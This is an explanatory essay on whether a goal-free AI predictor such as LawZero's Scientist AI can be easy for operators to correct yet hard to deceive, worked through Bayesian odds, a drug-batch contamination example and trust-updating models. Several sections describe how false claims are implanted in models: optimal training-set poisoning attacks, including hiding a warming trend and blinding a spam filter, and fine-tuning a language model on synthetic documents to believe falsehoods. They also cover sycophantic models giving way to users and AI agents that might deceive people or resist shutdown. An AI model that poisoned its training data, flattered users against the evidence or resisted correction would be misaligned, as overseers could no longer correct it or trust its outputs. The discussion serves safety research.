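# Can an AI predictor be easy for its operators to correct and hard for anyone to deceive?

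## A predictor that treats what people say as evidence

An AI predictor takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Today's chatbots also hold conversations, follow instructions and act on their users' behalf. Some researchers want to build predictors that do none of these things and have no goals of their own. Such a predictor would treat whatever people write or say as fallible evidence about the world.

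Any predictor of this kind will sometimes be wrong, and its operators, the people or bodies responsible for running it, will want to correct it. The natural way is to tell it the truth. A correction is an input from an operator that is meant to replace a false belief with a true one, but it arrives in the same form as a lie or an honest mistake, as a statement that something is so. Philosophers call such statements testimony, and here the word covers anything a person or document states that reaches the predictor, whether in its training data or along with a question. A predictor that ignored all testimony would be safe from liars but impossible to correct by telling it anything, while one that accepted all testimony would be easy to correct and easy to deceive. Between these extremes, the result depends on how the predictor weighs evidence, for which there is a standard mathematical method.

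### Odds and likelihood ratios

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, is trying to build such a predictor. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* opens with an example in which the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Here, that 5% serves as the prior, the probability of a statement before some piece of evidence comes in. As odds, 5% is 1 to 19, or one chance of rain for every nineteen of a dry day.

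Now suppose that a weather service forecasts rain the evening before. Suppose too that this service forecasts rain before 80% of the days that turn out wet and before 10% of the days that stay dry. The forecast is then eight times more probable if rain is coming than if it is not. That figure of eight is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs such updates, multiplies the odds by it:

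posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/19 × 8 = 8/19

Odds of 8 to 19 correspond to a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. This is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account.

The calculation depends only on how much more often the weather service forecasts rain when rain is coming than when it isn't, so the service need not be honest or well-meaning. A service that forecast rain every evening would have a likelihood ratio of one, and its forecasts would not change the odds. A second forecast shifts the odds only as far as it adds new information. If another service with the same record uses its own instruments, and its errors are independent of the first service's, its forecast of rain raises the odds to 64 to 19, about 77%. If it merely copies the first service, the odds stay the same.

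### The Scientist AI

LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, calls its system the Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had proposed the idea that February in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argued that AI agents with goals might deceive people or escape their control, and that a system built to explain the world could deliver many of the same benefits with less danger. They sketched two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would have an explicit measure of uncertainty. Scientists could use the system for research, and it could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

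Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the formal version a year later in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor is "disinterested" because its score in training depends on how well its probabilities fit a fixed body of data, and never on what happens after somebody reads its answers. LawZero uses the example of a footballer who predicts defeat and then plays badly in order to be right to show what training must never reward.

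Raw text first passes through a contextualizer, which records each item as either a factual observation or a communication act. The predictor takes factual observations as true, and Bengio and colleagues reserve them for direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something, with the venue and date attached. In the paper's example, the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset records as true only that the Society stated this in 2025. The claim itself remains an open hypothesis, which should end up with a negligible probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data. Strings that are neither true nor false are also recorded as communication acts, so "Hello!" becomes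 the fact that a certain person said "Hello!".

The boundary between facts and communication acts is less clear than the definition suggests. The same paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact to write in factual form, and LawZero adds that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are conclusions that scientists drew from many measurements, rather than measurements, computations or proofs themselves. Yet elsewhere the paper enters scientific theories as communication acts, so that the predictor need not accept the current consensus as ground truth. Somebody will have to decide which treatment a given sentence gets. The choice matters because the mathematics assumes that every observation in the dataset is true. The predictor can weigh a false claim against other explanations of why somebody made it if the contextualizer records it as a communication act,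 but it will take the claim as a premise if it is recorded as a factual observation.

For communication acts, then, the truth of the claim is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that has to be inferred from its effects. A component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses that might bear on a question. Whenever a source asserts a claim x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations of the assertion. It may also propose others, such as that the source was lying or repeating a rumour, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to receive relatively high probabilities, because a single fact can explain many utterances at once. If a compound really has a certain property, that explains a laboratory report, a patent and a textbook together, whereas an account based only on who said what needs a separate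 explanation for each. They list this as an assumption that experiments should test. Each record includes its source, venue and date so that the predictor can learn which sources are reliable, but how well it would learn this also needs to be tested.

In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues ask what would happen if somebody flooded the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would come to repeat the claim, and each further copy would make the fault harder to repair. They argue that with contextualized data, each declaration teaches the model only about the people who make it. Taken literally, that is too strong. By Bayes' rule, a declaration leaves the odds of a flat Earth unchanged only if people would make it equally often whether the Earth was flat or round. That is nearly true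 of flat-Earth slogans, and the other evidence is overwhelming anyway. But if it were true of all testimony, the predictor could learn only about speakers from what they said, and its operators could not correct it by speaking to it.

The next stage is the predictor itself. Write D₍ₙ₎ for a dataset of n records and P₀ for the prior, which in this design is a very broad distribution over possible causal models of the world, weighted towards those with short descriptions. The target of training is the posterior

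Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D₍ₙ₎),

the probability of a statement y in a context x, given the whole dataset. Nobody can compute this exactly. The predictor, Q, is a neural network, and training pushes its answer Q(y | x) towards Pₙ(y | x) with an objective that reaches zero only when the two agree on every question. Q can answer at once, or it can average its answers over several sets of hypotheses from the Explainer, which takes longer and should be more coherent. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

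Testimony supplied with a question enters the predictor through the context x, and conditioning on x means taking x as true. If the context contains "the batch is clean", the predictor will answer as if the batch were clean, whoever typed the words. Bengio and colleagues therefore require newly imported documents to go through the contextualizer first, so that the predictor conditions on "the supplier wrote that the batch is clean" and draws its own conclusion about the batch.

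Finally, ordinary software around the predictor, which the paper calls the scaffold, decides what to release and can withhold an answer that looks too dangerous.

### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues specify what the contextualizer must achieve, but they give no algorithm for it and report no experiments. Their accuracy results hold in the limit of enough data and computing power, and depend on assumptions about language and training that they defend informally. They propose training the Scientist AI from a randomly initialised network rather than converting an existing chatbot, though they think a language model retrained on contextualized data could supply useful evidence.

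As of late November 2026, the publications listed on LawZero's *Research* page included no trained Scientist AI. The one experimental paper there tests whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect that somebody has disturbed their internal activations. Fornasiere and colleagues describe work on the Scientist AI as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components, and in September LawZero (2026) reported a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, evidence on how such a system responds to true and false statements has to come from theory and from experiments on ordinary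 language models.

### Why a predictor without goals still needs correcting

Bengio and colleagues define "honest", a word in the title of their 2026 paper, as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An honest predictor in this sense reports the probability that its prior and data support, and does not adjust it to influence what happens. They say explicitly that such a predictor can be mistaken.

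The predictor can go wrong in several ways. The data may be thin or unrepresentative, or the contextualizer may have recorded something wrongly. The prior may give too little weight to the true explanation, for example if the truth is complicated and the prior favours short descriptions. The model class, which is the set of causal models the predictor can consider, may not contain the right one. The paper assumes that it does, on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express any known scientific theory. Even if the ideal posterior is right, the network may approximate it badly on some questions.

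These faults call for different remedies. More computing power brings Q closer to Pₙ, which helps if the fault lies in the approximation, but if the fault lies in the data, Pₙ is itself mistaken. The authors state that their safety theorem takes Pₙ as its standard and does not settle whether Pₙ recognises the relevant hazards. The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The most common reason for an operator to correct a predictor is that the operator knows what the dataset lacks and can supply it.

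A predictor may also need new information when it is working correctly. If it is well calibrated, about one in a hundred of the statements it gives a 1% probability will be true. For each true statement, its estimate is far too low, and a person with direct knowledge of the case can know that.

### False testimony, and batch 12

False testimony can reach the predictor from three kinds of source. Poisoned inputs are documents that somebody has planted in the training data or in the material the system fetches while answering. Malicious users type falsehoods into their queries. Mistaken overseers are genuine operators who believe something untrue and pass it on as a correction.

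In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the training data adversarially, and their guarantees don't cover hostile queries, though they expect the design to weaken some attacks of both kinds. They don't discuss mistaken overseers in comparable detail. Yet mistaken overseers may be the hardest of the three cases, because whatever makes an operator's true corrections persuasive, such as a verified identity and a good record, also makes the operator's errors persuasive.

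We can compare them using one invented example, in which a predictor helps a pharmaceutical company decide which batches of a drug to ship. It gives the statement "drug batch 12 is contaminated" a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Then someone tells it that batch 12 is contaminated.

If an operator says the batch is contaminated and it is, the statement is a correction, and a predictor that ignores it may help send a harmful drug to patients. The same statement would be false testimony if the batch were clean, and it might come from a competitor who wants the company to destroy good stock, a forged laboratory report, or a quality inspector who mixed up two samples. In each case, the contextualizer should record only that a particular source made the claim at a particular time. The predictor then has to estimate how much more likely that event is if the batch is contaminated than if it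 is clean.

Suppose the speaker is an inspector who would report 90% of contaminated batches and wrongly report 1% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds of contamination become 90 to 99 and the probability rises from 1% to about 48%. The inspector's record is good by most standards, but the predictor still assigns a slightly higher probability to batch 12 being clean. An anonymous message that a prankster would have sent whether or not the batch was contaminated has a likelihood ratio of one, so it leaves the probability at 1%.

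## What the two properties are and why they conflict

The inspector's report raised the probability that batch 12 is contaminated from 1% to about 48%. This counts as a successful correction if the operators hold back every batch above 20%, but not if they hold back only batches above 50%. The definitions therefore need a cut-off, which the operators fix in advance. The predictor *adopts* a statement if it gives the statement at least that probability after receiving the input.

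Correctability (C) is the probability that the predictor adopts a correction when the correction is true. Robustness to false testimony (R) is the probability that it does not adopt a statement when the statement is false. Both are averages over many cases, so they depend on who supplies the corrections and statements as well as on the predictor. The same system might have an R of 0.99 against careless rumours and 0.3 against a skilled forger.

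Neither C nor R means much without the other. A predictor that adopts every statement has C = 1 and R = 0, one that adopts nothing has C = 0 and R = 1, and one that decides by coin toss has C = 1/2 and R = 1/2. None of these predictors uses evidence, and C + R = 1 for each. Any gain from weighing evidence raises the sum above 1.

### Agreeableness, stubbornness and shutdown

An agreeable system has a high C and a low R. In language models, researchers call this fault sycophancy, which *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines as affirming what a user believes or prefers at the expense of independent judgement. The same paper allows that a model may be right to change its answer when new evidence comes in. But a user's opinion is itself evidence, which makes it hard to tell sycophancy from reasonable updating. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the two by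 asking a model for the same probability under three conditions: with neutral evidence only, with the opinion of an unnamed third party added, and with that opinion presented as the user's own. Suppose the answers are 40%, 50% and 65%. The first 10-point rise may be a reasonable response to learning that somebody holds the opinion. The remaining 15 points come only from whose opinion it is, and Atwell and colleagues count them as sycophancy. The test suits a chatbot's users better than a predictor's operators, who often know more than a stranger and may deserve some of the extra weight.

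A predictor can also have a low R for reasons unrelated to agreeableness. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates models that knew the right answer but gave way under pressure from models that never knew it, a distinction that a count of wrong answers misses. A predictor that doesn't try to please anyone should avoid the first fault, but it can still adopt a falsehood because it has no information that contradicts it.

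Stubbornness is the opposite fault. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) uses the word for capable models that reject valid corrections, perhaps because they rely too heavily on what they learned in training. Strictly, a stubborn predictor changes its prediction less than the evidence warrants. A predictor that changes its prediction by the right amount can still have a low C, and an operator who happens to be right will find it just as frustrating.

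Correctability also differs from corrigibility, a term that AI safety researchers mostly use for an agent's willingness to let people shut it down or modify it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) traces the idea to Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, and sets out a narrower version by Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also requires that any successors the agent builds respect shutdown commands. These conditions all concern what an agent does. A predictor without goals has no reason to resist shutdown, but it could still give contamination a probability of 1% after every inspector in the company had reported it. An agent could also shut down on request while giving no credence to the operator's reason for asking. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*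 (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), however, uses "corrigibility" for a medical model's acceptance of valid corrective evidence, which is close to C.

### The argument from identical inputs

The conflict between C and R follows from two premises.

1. The predictor's response depends only on what reaches it.
2. A deceiver can produce the same input as an honest operator.

The predictor therefore adopts the statement with the same probability p whether the operator or the deceiver sends it. Then C = p and R = 1 − p, so their sum is 1, which is no better than deciding by coin toss.

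The first premise is hard to deny. "What reaches it" covers the training data, the wording of the message, the recorded source and date, and any attached documents. Bengio and colleagues build the premise into their design, in which the prior, the model class and the data determine the predictor's outputs. A predictor that also used random numbers would still give each response with the same probability whenever it received the same input. The state of batch 12 and the intentions of the person typing can affect the answer only if they leave a trace in the input. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor computes its answer, so it applies equally to a more intelligent predictor.

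Designers can do more about the second premise, although it holds exactly for honest mistakes. An inspector who has mixed up two samples sends the same message that one who had not would send, from the same account and with the same confidence, and needs no skill at forgery. For liars, the premise is often only partly true. A lying competitor may not know how the laboratory numbers its samples, or may lack the raw measurements that usually come with a report. The inputs that accompany true statements then differ somewhat from those that accompany false ones, and the size of that difference limits C + R.

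### The limit on C + R

Let T(x) be the probability of input x when the statement is true, and F(x) its probability when the statement is false. In both cases somebody has made the statement, and x includes everything that comes with it. The standard measure of the gap between T and F is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |T(x) − F(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. (This D has nothing to do with the dataset D₍ₙ₎.) It is 0 if true and false statements arrive with exactly the same inputs in the same proportions, and 1 if no input ever accompanies both.

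Now let a(x) be the probability that the predictor adopts the statement on receiving x. Then

C = Σ T(x) a(x)

R = 1 − Σ F(x) a(x)

C + R = 1 + Σ [T(x) − F(x)] a(x).

Since a(x) lies between 0 and 1, the last sum is largest when the predictor always adopts the statement on inputs where T(x) is greater than F(x) and never adopts it elsewhere. The sum then consists of all the positive differences. T and F each add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference, which is D. Hence

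C + R ≤ 1 + D.

If D is 0, this is the argument from identical inputs again.

Cryptographers rely on the same fact, but they want D to be close to 0, whereas a predictor's operators want it close to 1. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) calls D the statistical distance and notes that it limits how well any algorithm can tell two distributions apart, even with unlimited computing power. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) uses D to limit how well an adversary can work out which of two inputs lies behind a masked query to a cloud-based language model.

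Suppose D is 0.6, so that C + R can be at most 1.6. This could happen, for example, if 60% of true statements come with evidence that no false statement has, 60% of false statements come with signs that no true statement has, and the remaining 40% of each kind look exactly alike. The predictor can sort the clear cases perfectly, but it needs a policy for the ambiguous ones. If it adopts all of them, C is 1 and R is 0.6. If it adopts none, C is 0.6 and R is 1, and if it adopts half of them at random, both are 0.8. A stricter policy raises R and lowers C by the same amount, and a laxer one does the reverse, so their sum stays at 1.6. Better evidence raises the limit. If the company began to require a photograph of the culture plate with every report, and this settled half of the ambiguous cases of each kind, D would rise to 0.8 and both properties could reach 0.9.

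Evidence usually comes in degrees, which makes the trade-off between C and R worse. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, describes a judge who receives a signal of varying strength and says yes when it exceeds a criterion. The judge's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average signal for true statements and the average for false ones, in standard deviations. If both kinds of signal follow bell curves of equal width, a D of 0.6 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.68. A criterion halfway between the averages gives C = R = 0.8, as before. Raising the criterion until R reaches 0.95 lowers C to about 0.52, and at an R of 0.99, C is 0.26. The predictor reaches the limit only when the criterion is at the midpoint.

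Some evidence suggests that language models behave this way. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately biased models' answers in either direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity shifted reliably in only three. Over all 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. If D starts at 0.6, a change of that size would move the limit on C + R by about 0.04. An instruction to be more sceptical would therefore probably increase robustness mostly by reducing correctability.

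Other studies have also found signs of this conflict. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy and useful updating partly share internal components, so reducing one risks reducing the other. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested audio models and found that more forceful user feedback could increase both harmful and beneficial changes of answer. Xiao and colleagues found that the training methods that made a medical model firmest under pressure also left it hardest to correct. These results do not show that the models have reached the limit of the trade-off. Better training could still improve both properties at once, because a true correction in such tests often comes with evidence that a well-informed reader would recognise.

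### Batch 12 and the impostors

The limit on C + R concerns telling true statements from false ones once they have been made. The fact that a statement was made at all is also evidence, and impostors weaken that evidence too.

Suppose the predictor receives one message about each batch, which consists of the single word "contaminated" or "clean". A share h of the messages comes from genuine operators. They say "contaminated" with probability 0.95 if the batch is contaminated and 0.02 if it is not, which makes them slightly worse than the inspector in the earlier example. The rest come from impostors, who always say "contaminated". Nothing in a message shows which kind of sender wrote it. The likelihood ratio of the message "contaminated" is then

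[0.95h + (1 − h)] / [0.02h + (1 − h)].

With the same 1% prior as before, this gives the following results.

| Share of genuine messages, h | Likelihood ratio | Cap on the ratio, 1/(1 − h) | Probability that the batch is contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | none | 32% |
| 0.99 | 31.9 | 100 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 10 | 7.6% |

Counting batches shows why the probability falls so fast. Out of 10,000 batches, 100 are contaminated and 9,900 are clean. With no impostors, the operators correctly report 95 of the contaminated batches and wrongly report 198 of the clean ones, so even then most alarms are false. If 1% of the messages come from impostors, they add 99 false alarms. If 10% do, they add 990, which brings the total to nearly 1,200 false alarms and fewer than 100 true ones.

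The cap holds because the top of the fraction is a probability, which can't exceed 1, and the bottom is at least 1 − h. Impostors say "contaminated" about that share of the clean batches whatever the genuine operators do. So no such message can multiply the odds of contamination by more than 1/(1 − h), even if the genuine operators never make a mistake. With 10% impostors, a message could even then raise the probability of contamination from 1% to only about 9%. The cap also holds if the impostors attack only clean batches, provided they still send a share 1 − h of the messages about those batches.

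A message can therefore convince the predictor of an unlikely truth only if impostors send very few of the messages. To raise a statement's probability from 1% to 50%, a message has to multiply the odds by 99, which is impossible if impostors send more than one message in 99. For a statement with a prior probability of one in a million, the limit is about one message in a million. This assumes the predictor knows h. If it has to estimate h from the messages, a surprising message will also make its sender look less genuine.

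If batch 12 really is contaminated and the predictor stays at 7.6%, it has still calculated the posterior correctly. It assigns the same figure after every "contaminated" message. With a cut-off of 50%, it adopts none of these messages, so C = 0 and R = 1. With a cut-off of 5%, it adopts all of them, so C = 1 and R = 0. Each message is informative about the batch, since it multiplies the odds by eight, but the predictor can't tell one such message from another, so C + R stays at 1.

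The cap is higher if the impostors cannot copy the genuine message exactly. Suppose genuine reports carry a sample number in the right format and only a tenth of the impostors' messages do. With h at 0.9, a message in that format could multiply the odds by up to 91 instead of 10. Credentials such as passwords and digital signatures are attractive for the same reason.

### Teaching and poisoning as one problem

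Operators can also correct a predictor by changing its training data, and attackers can corrupt it the same way. Researchers who study machine teaching treat correction and corruption as one mathematical problem. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes the field as the search for the best training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model. This reverses ordinary machine learning, which starts with data and produces a model.

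*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how powerful choosing a learner's examples can be. A learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, below which every item is negative and above which every item is positive. To place the threshold within 0.001, it needs about 1,000 examples if they arrive at random, and about ten if it can choose which items to ask about. A teacher who already knows the answer needs only two, a negative example just below the threshold and a positive one just above it. Someone who wants to teach the learner a false threshold also needs only two examples, one on each side of the false value, and one of them will be mislabeled.

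In general, the person choosing the training set S solves

minimise Risk(θ) + η · Cost(S), where θ = Learn(S).

Here θ is the model that the learner derives from S, Risk measures how far that model is from the one the chooser wants, Cost measures the number or size of the interventions, and η sets the weight the chooser gives to Cost. The problem is bilevel because the learner's optimisation sits inside the chooser's. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote the attacker's task in this form and noted "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker". Zhu and colleagues later called poisoning a special case of machine teaching. Whether the target is true or false, and whether the chooser is kind or malicious, affects the mathematics only through the choice of Risk and Cost.

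One of Mei and Zhu's examples uses records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data slopes downward by 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. Their imaginary attacker wants to hide the trend by altering the records as little as possible, and the best method depends on how the alteration is measured. If large changes count disproportionately, the attacker should spread small changes over the whole century. If the slope is exactly −0.1, no year has to change by more than five days. If only the total number of days altered counts, the best attack changes one year by about 170 days, which anyone who looked at the data would notice. Suppose a forger had already flattened the record and a climatologist with limited access wanted the fitted line to show the warming again. The climatologist would face the same problem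 as the attacker, with a different target slope. Zhu's project page *Machine Teaching* likewise lists repairing faulty training data and designing optimal attacks as applications of the same method.

The method works better when its user knows more about the learner. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely. In an experiment on a spam filter, their attack made the filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232 on their measure, compared with 390 for a simpler approach. Operators usually have an advantage because they know their own system better than outsiders do. But an attacker can reduce this advantage by asking the system questions and studying its answers, much as Zhu and colleagues suggest that a teacher could probe a student whose settings are unknown.

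Even a friendly teacher may have reason to say something false. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the slope of a line but shrinks its estimate towards zero as a precaution. If the true slope is 1, an honest example at x = 1 has y = 1, and with their settings the learner estimates a slope of 0.5. The teacher has to show it y = 2 to get an estimate of 1. A predictor with a sceptical prior discounts testimony in much the same way. An operator who knows that the predictor will discount an honest report may be tempted to exaggerate, and a predictor that has learned to expect exaggeration will discount the next report further.

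### Whether the truth is easier to teach

Other evidence gives a learner some protection against deception, because it supports true claims and contradicts false ones, but the protection is only as strong as the evidence the learner has on the exact point in dispute. In the threshold example, suppose the learner has seen 1,000 correctly labelled examples spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is 0.3. About 200 of those examples fall between 0.3 and 0.5, so if the learner simply minimises its errors, a deceiver would need more than that number of false examples to move its estimate to 0.5. But moving the estimate to 0.3005 would probably contradict at most one example.

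Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found a similar pattern in a language model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. To try to weaken the resulting belief, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Conceivable falsehoods mostly survived, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, about which the model had very little other evidence. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, despite plenty of other evidence about gravity, used that law to solve physics problems but could identify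 it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

A further difficulty is that a correction, by definition, replaces a false belief, so before it arrives the predictor's evidence, as the predictor has weighed it, favours the falsehood. If batch 12 is contaminated, the good record of the other batches counts against the truth. The predictor is then harder to convince of the truth than of the lie, because a deceiver who wanted to ship the batch would only have to say that it was clean, which the predictor already believes.

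The objection does hold when a correction provides, or leads the predictor to, new evidence that a deceiver could not have supplied. A mathematician can attach a proof for the predictor to check, a programmer can point to a computation that it can have rerun, and an inspector can ask for a fresh sample from batch 12. These tests will usually distinguish true claims from false ones, so D rises and both properties can improve together. The contextualizer could record all three as factual observations.

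Supporting evidence can also mislead if someone has selected it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a Bayesian reasoner who asks for data from a chatbot that chooses data to fit what the reasoner already believes. If the reasoner treats the data as a fair sample, it can become more confident without getting closer to the truth. A supplier could do the same with batch 12 by forwarding four tests that found nothing and leaving out the fifth. All four reports would be genuine and would pass individual checks. To discount them properly, the predictor would need to know that the supplier had chosen which results to send.

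## When a surprising correction discredits the person who makes it

The inspector who reported batch 12 had a known record, so the predictor could work out how much to rely on the report. Many sources have no such record. If a newly hired inspector says that the batch is contaminated, the predictor has to estimate together whether the claim is true and how reliable the inspector is, using the claim as part of its evidence about the inspector. A surprising claim then lowers the estimated reliability of whoever makes it, even if it is true.

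### Belief and trust after one report

Bovens and Hartmann compare two extreme kinds of source in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*. Truth-tellers always report correctly, while randomizers flip a coin to decide whether to affirm or deny a claim. Suppose the predictor's trust in the new inspector, meaning the probability it assigns to her being a truth-teller, is 80%, and the remaining 20% is the probability that she is a randomizer. She reports that batch 12 is contaminated, a claim with a prior probability of 1%.

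In 1,000 cases like this one, 10 batches are contaminated. All 8 truth-tellers who inspect them report contamination, as does one of the 2 randomizers. The other 990 batches are clean. The 792 truth-tellers who inspect those say so, but 99 of the 198 randomizers report contamination. Of the 108 reports of contamination, 9 are true and 8 come from truth-tellers. The inspector's report therefore raises the probability that batch 12 is contaminated from 1% to only 8.3%, and it lowers trust in the inspector from 0.8 to about 0.07.

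In their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann treat a source's reliability as unknown in this way. If t is the trust before the report, p the prior of the claim and a the probability that an unreliable source would assert it, then

new trust = tp / [tp + (1 − t)a].

Trust in a source falls after a report whenever p, the claim's prior probability, is smaller than a, the probability that an unreliable source would assert the claim. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) repeats an example from the book in which p is 0.3, a is 0.9, and one report halves trust from 0.5 to 0.25.

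The loss of trust carries over to other subjects. At a trust of 0.8, the inspector's word would raise the probability of an unrelated claim from 50% to 90%. At 0.07, it would raise it to only 54%, and a report that batch 13 is also contaminated would raise the probability of that contamination from 1% to about 1.2%. If a laboratory then confirmed that batch 12 was contaminated, trust would recover to 0.89, since 8 of the 9 true reports come from truth-tellers. Until then, the predictor gives less weight to the next report from an operator who was right about something unlikely.

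People react to surprising claims in much the same way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed participants claims attributed to a nurse or a drug addict, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants found claims from reliable sources more convincing, and they also rated a source less reliable when its claim was unexpected. Madsen and colleagues told 100 people that an economist was certain the UK stock market would crash within six months. The participants had rated a crash 29% likely and economists 0.64 reliable on average. Their trust in the economist fell after the forecast, then rose to 0.62 as two more economists agreed.

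### Why repeating the correction may not help

An operator whose correction fails will probably repeat it. Whether this helps depends on what the predictor expects an unreliable source to do.

| Behaviour of an unreliable source | After 1 report | After 5 reports | After 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 8.3% | 57% | 98% |
| Flips a coin once and sticks to the answer | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
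| Always says "contaminated" | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Consistency helps rule out a source that flips a coin each time, since it would soon contradict itself, but not careless people, who usually repeat their mistakes, or liars, who stick to their story. In the bottom row, the report is certain if the batch is contaminated and has a probability of 0.2 if it is clean, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. Further repetition doesn't raise the ratio, because reliable and unreliable sources would both repeat the report. The ratio is 1/(1 − t), the same cap that applied to anonymous messages, with doubt about one person in place of the share of impostors.

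David Hume made essentially this argument in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748). He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous still. In the bottom row of the table, the claim passes 50% only if

p > (1 − p)(1 − t),

so the claim has to be more probable than the combination of a false claim and an unreliable source. With a prior of 1%, that requires a trust of about 0.99. Hume also discussed an Indian prince who had never seen freezing weather and refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought that he had reasoned correctly.

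A confidently wrong predictor that expects unreliable sources to be persistent is in the prince's position. If it gives the truth a low enough prior, it could calculate every step correctly and still be impossible to correct by telling it the truth. Several sources could correct it more effectively than one, if they really are independent.

### What simulations find

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model of testimony allows any degree of reliability x, from 0 for a source that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. The learner has a current belief P in the claim and a distribution over x, whose average τ is its trust. As von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, set it out, a report in favour of the claim changes the belief to

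P′ = τP / [τP + (1 − τ)(1 − P)].

The learner then multiplies the weight of each possible x by xP + (1 − x)(1 − P), the probability that a source of that reliability would have made the report, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Because this probability depends on P, a source gains trust by agreeing with what the learner already believes.

This procedure can go badly wrong when a source repeats a surprising truth. Suppose trust starts at two-thirds, with the distribution that von Sydow and colleagues use, and the claim has a prior probability of 1%. The first report raises the claim's probability to 2.0% and lowers trust to 0.50. The second leaves the probability at about 2.0% and lowers trust to 0.41. The learner now treats the source as wrong more often than right, so the third report lowers the claim's probability to 1.4%.

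The learner makes an error here by storing its belief in the claim separately from its trust in the source. This loses the connection between them, which is that if the claim is true, the source has been right three times. A learner that tracks every combination of claim and reliability assigns the claim probabilities of 2.0%, 2.9% and 3.9% after the same three reports. With this starting distribution, the likelihood ratio after n reports is n + 1, so the claim would reach 50% after 98 reports. Von Sydow and colleagues call Olsson's agents "naive" Bayesians partly for this reason. The Scientist AI is trained to approximate the full calculation, so it would behave like Olsson's agents only if its network approximated that calculation poorly.

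*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared such agents with simpler ones whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66. Each agent received ten pieces of evidence from a single source. The two kinds performed similarly, though the agents that adjusted their trust did slightly worse when the source was right much more often than not. They did somewhat better than the fixed-trust agents when both kinds started with an accurate estimate of how often such claims were true.

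The 2019 simulations connected 50 agents in a network. The claim was always true, and each agent began at 50% belief in it. At each of 50 steps, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world. Agents whose belief passed a threshold sometimes told their neighbours. Each agent also had a "shadow", a copy that received the same evidence but heard from nobody. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, the communicating agents that adjusted their trust approached the truth fastest and were well ahead after about 20 steps. Later, the communicating agents with fixed trust overtook them. In some runs, groups of trust-adjusting agents had settled on opposite beliefs, and each group treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view. Von Sydow and colleagues argue that the slowest agents, the isolated ones with fixed trust, would do best in the end because they would eventually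 converge on the truth. When the evidence was right 80% or 90% of the time, adjusting trust made agents faster without this drawback.

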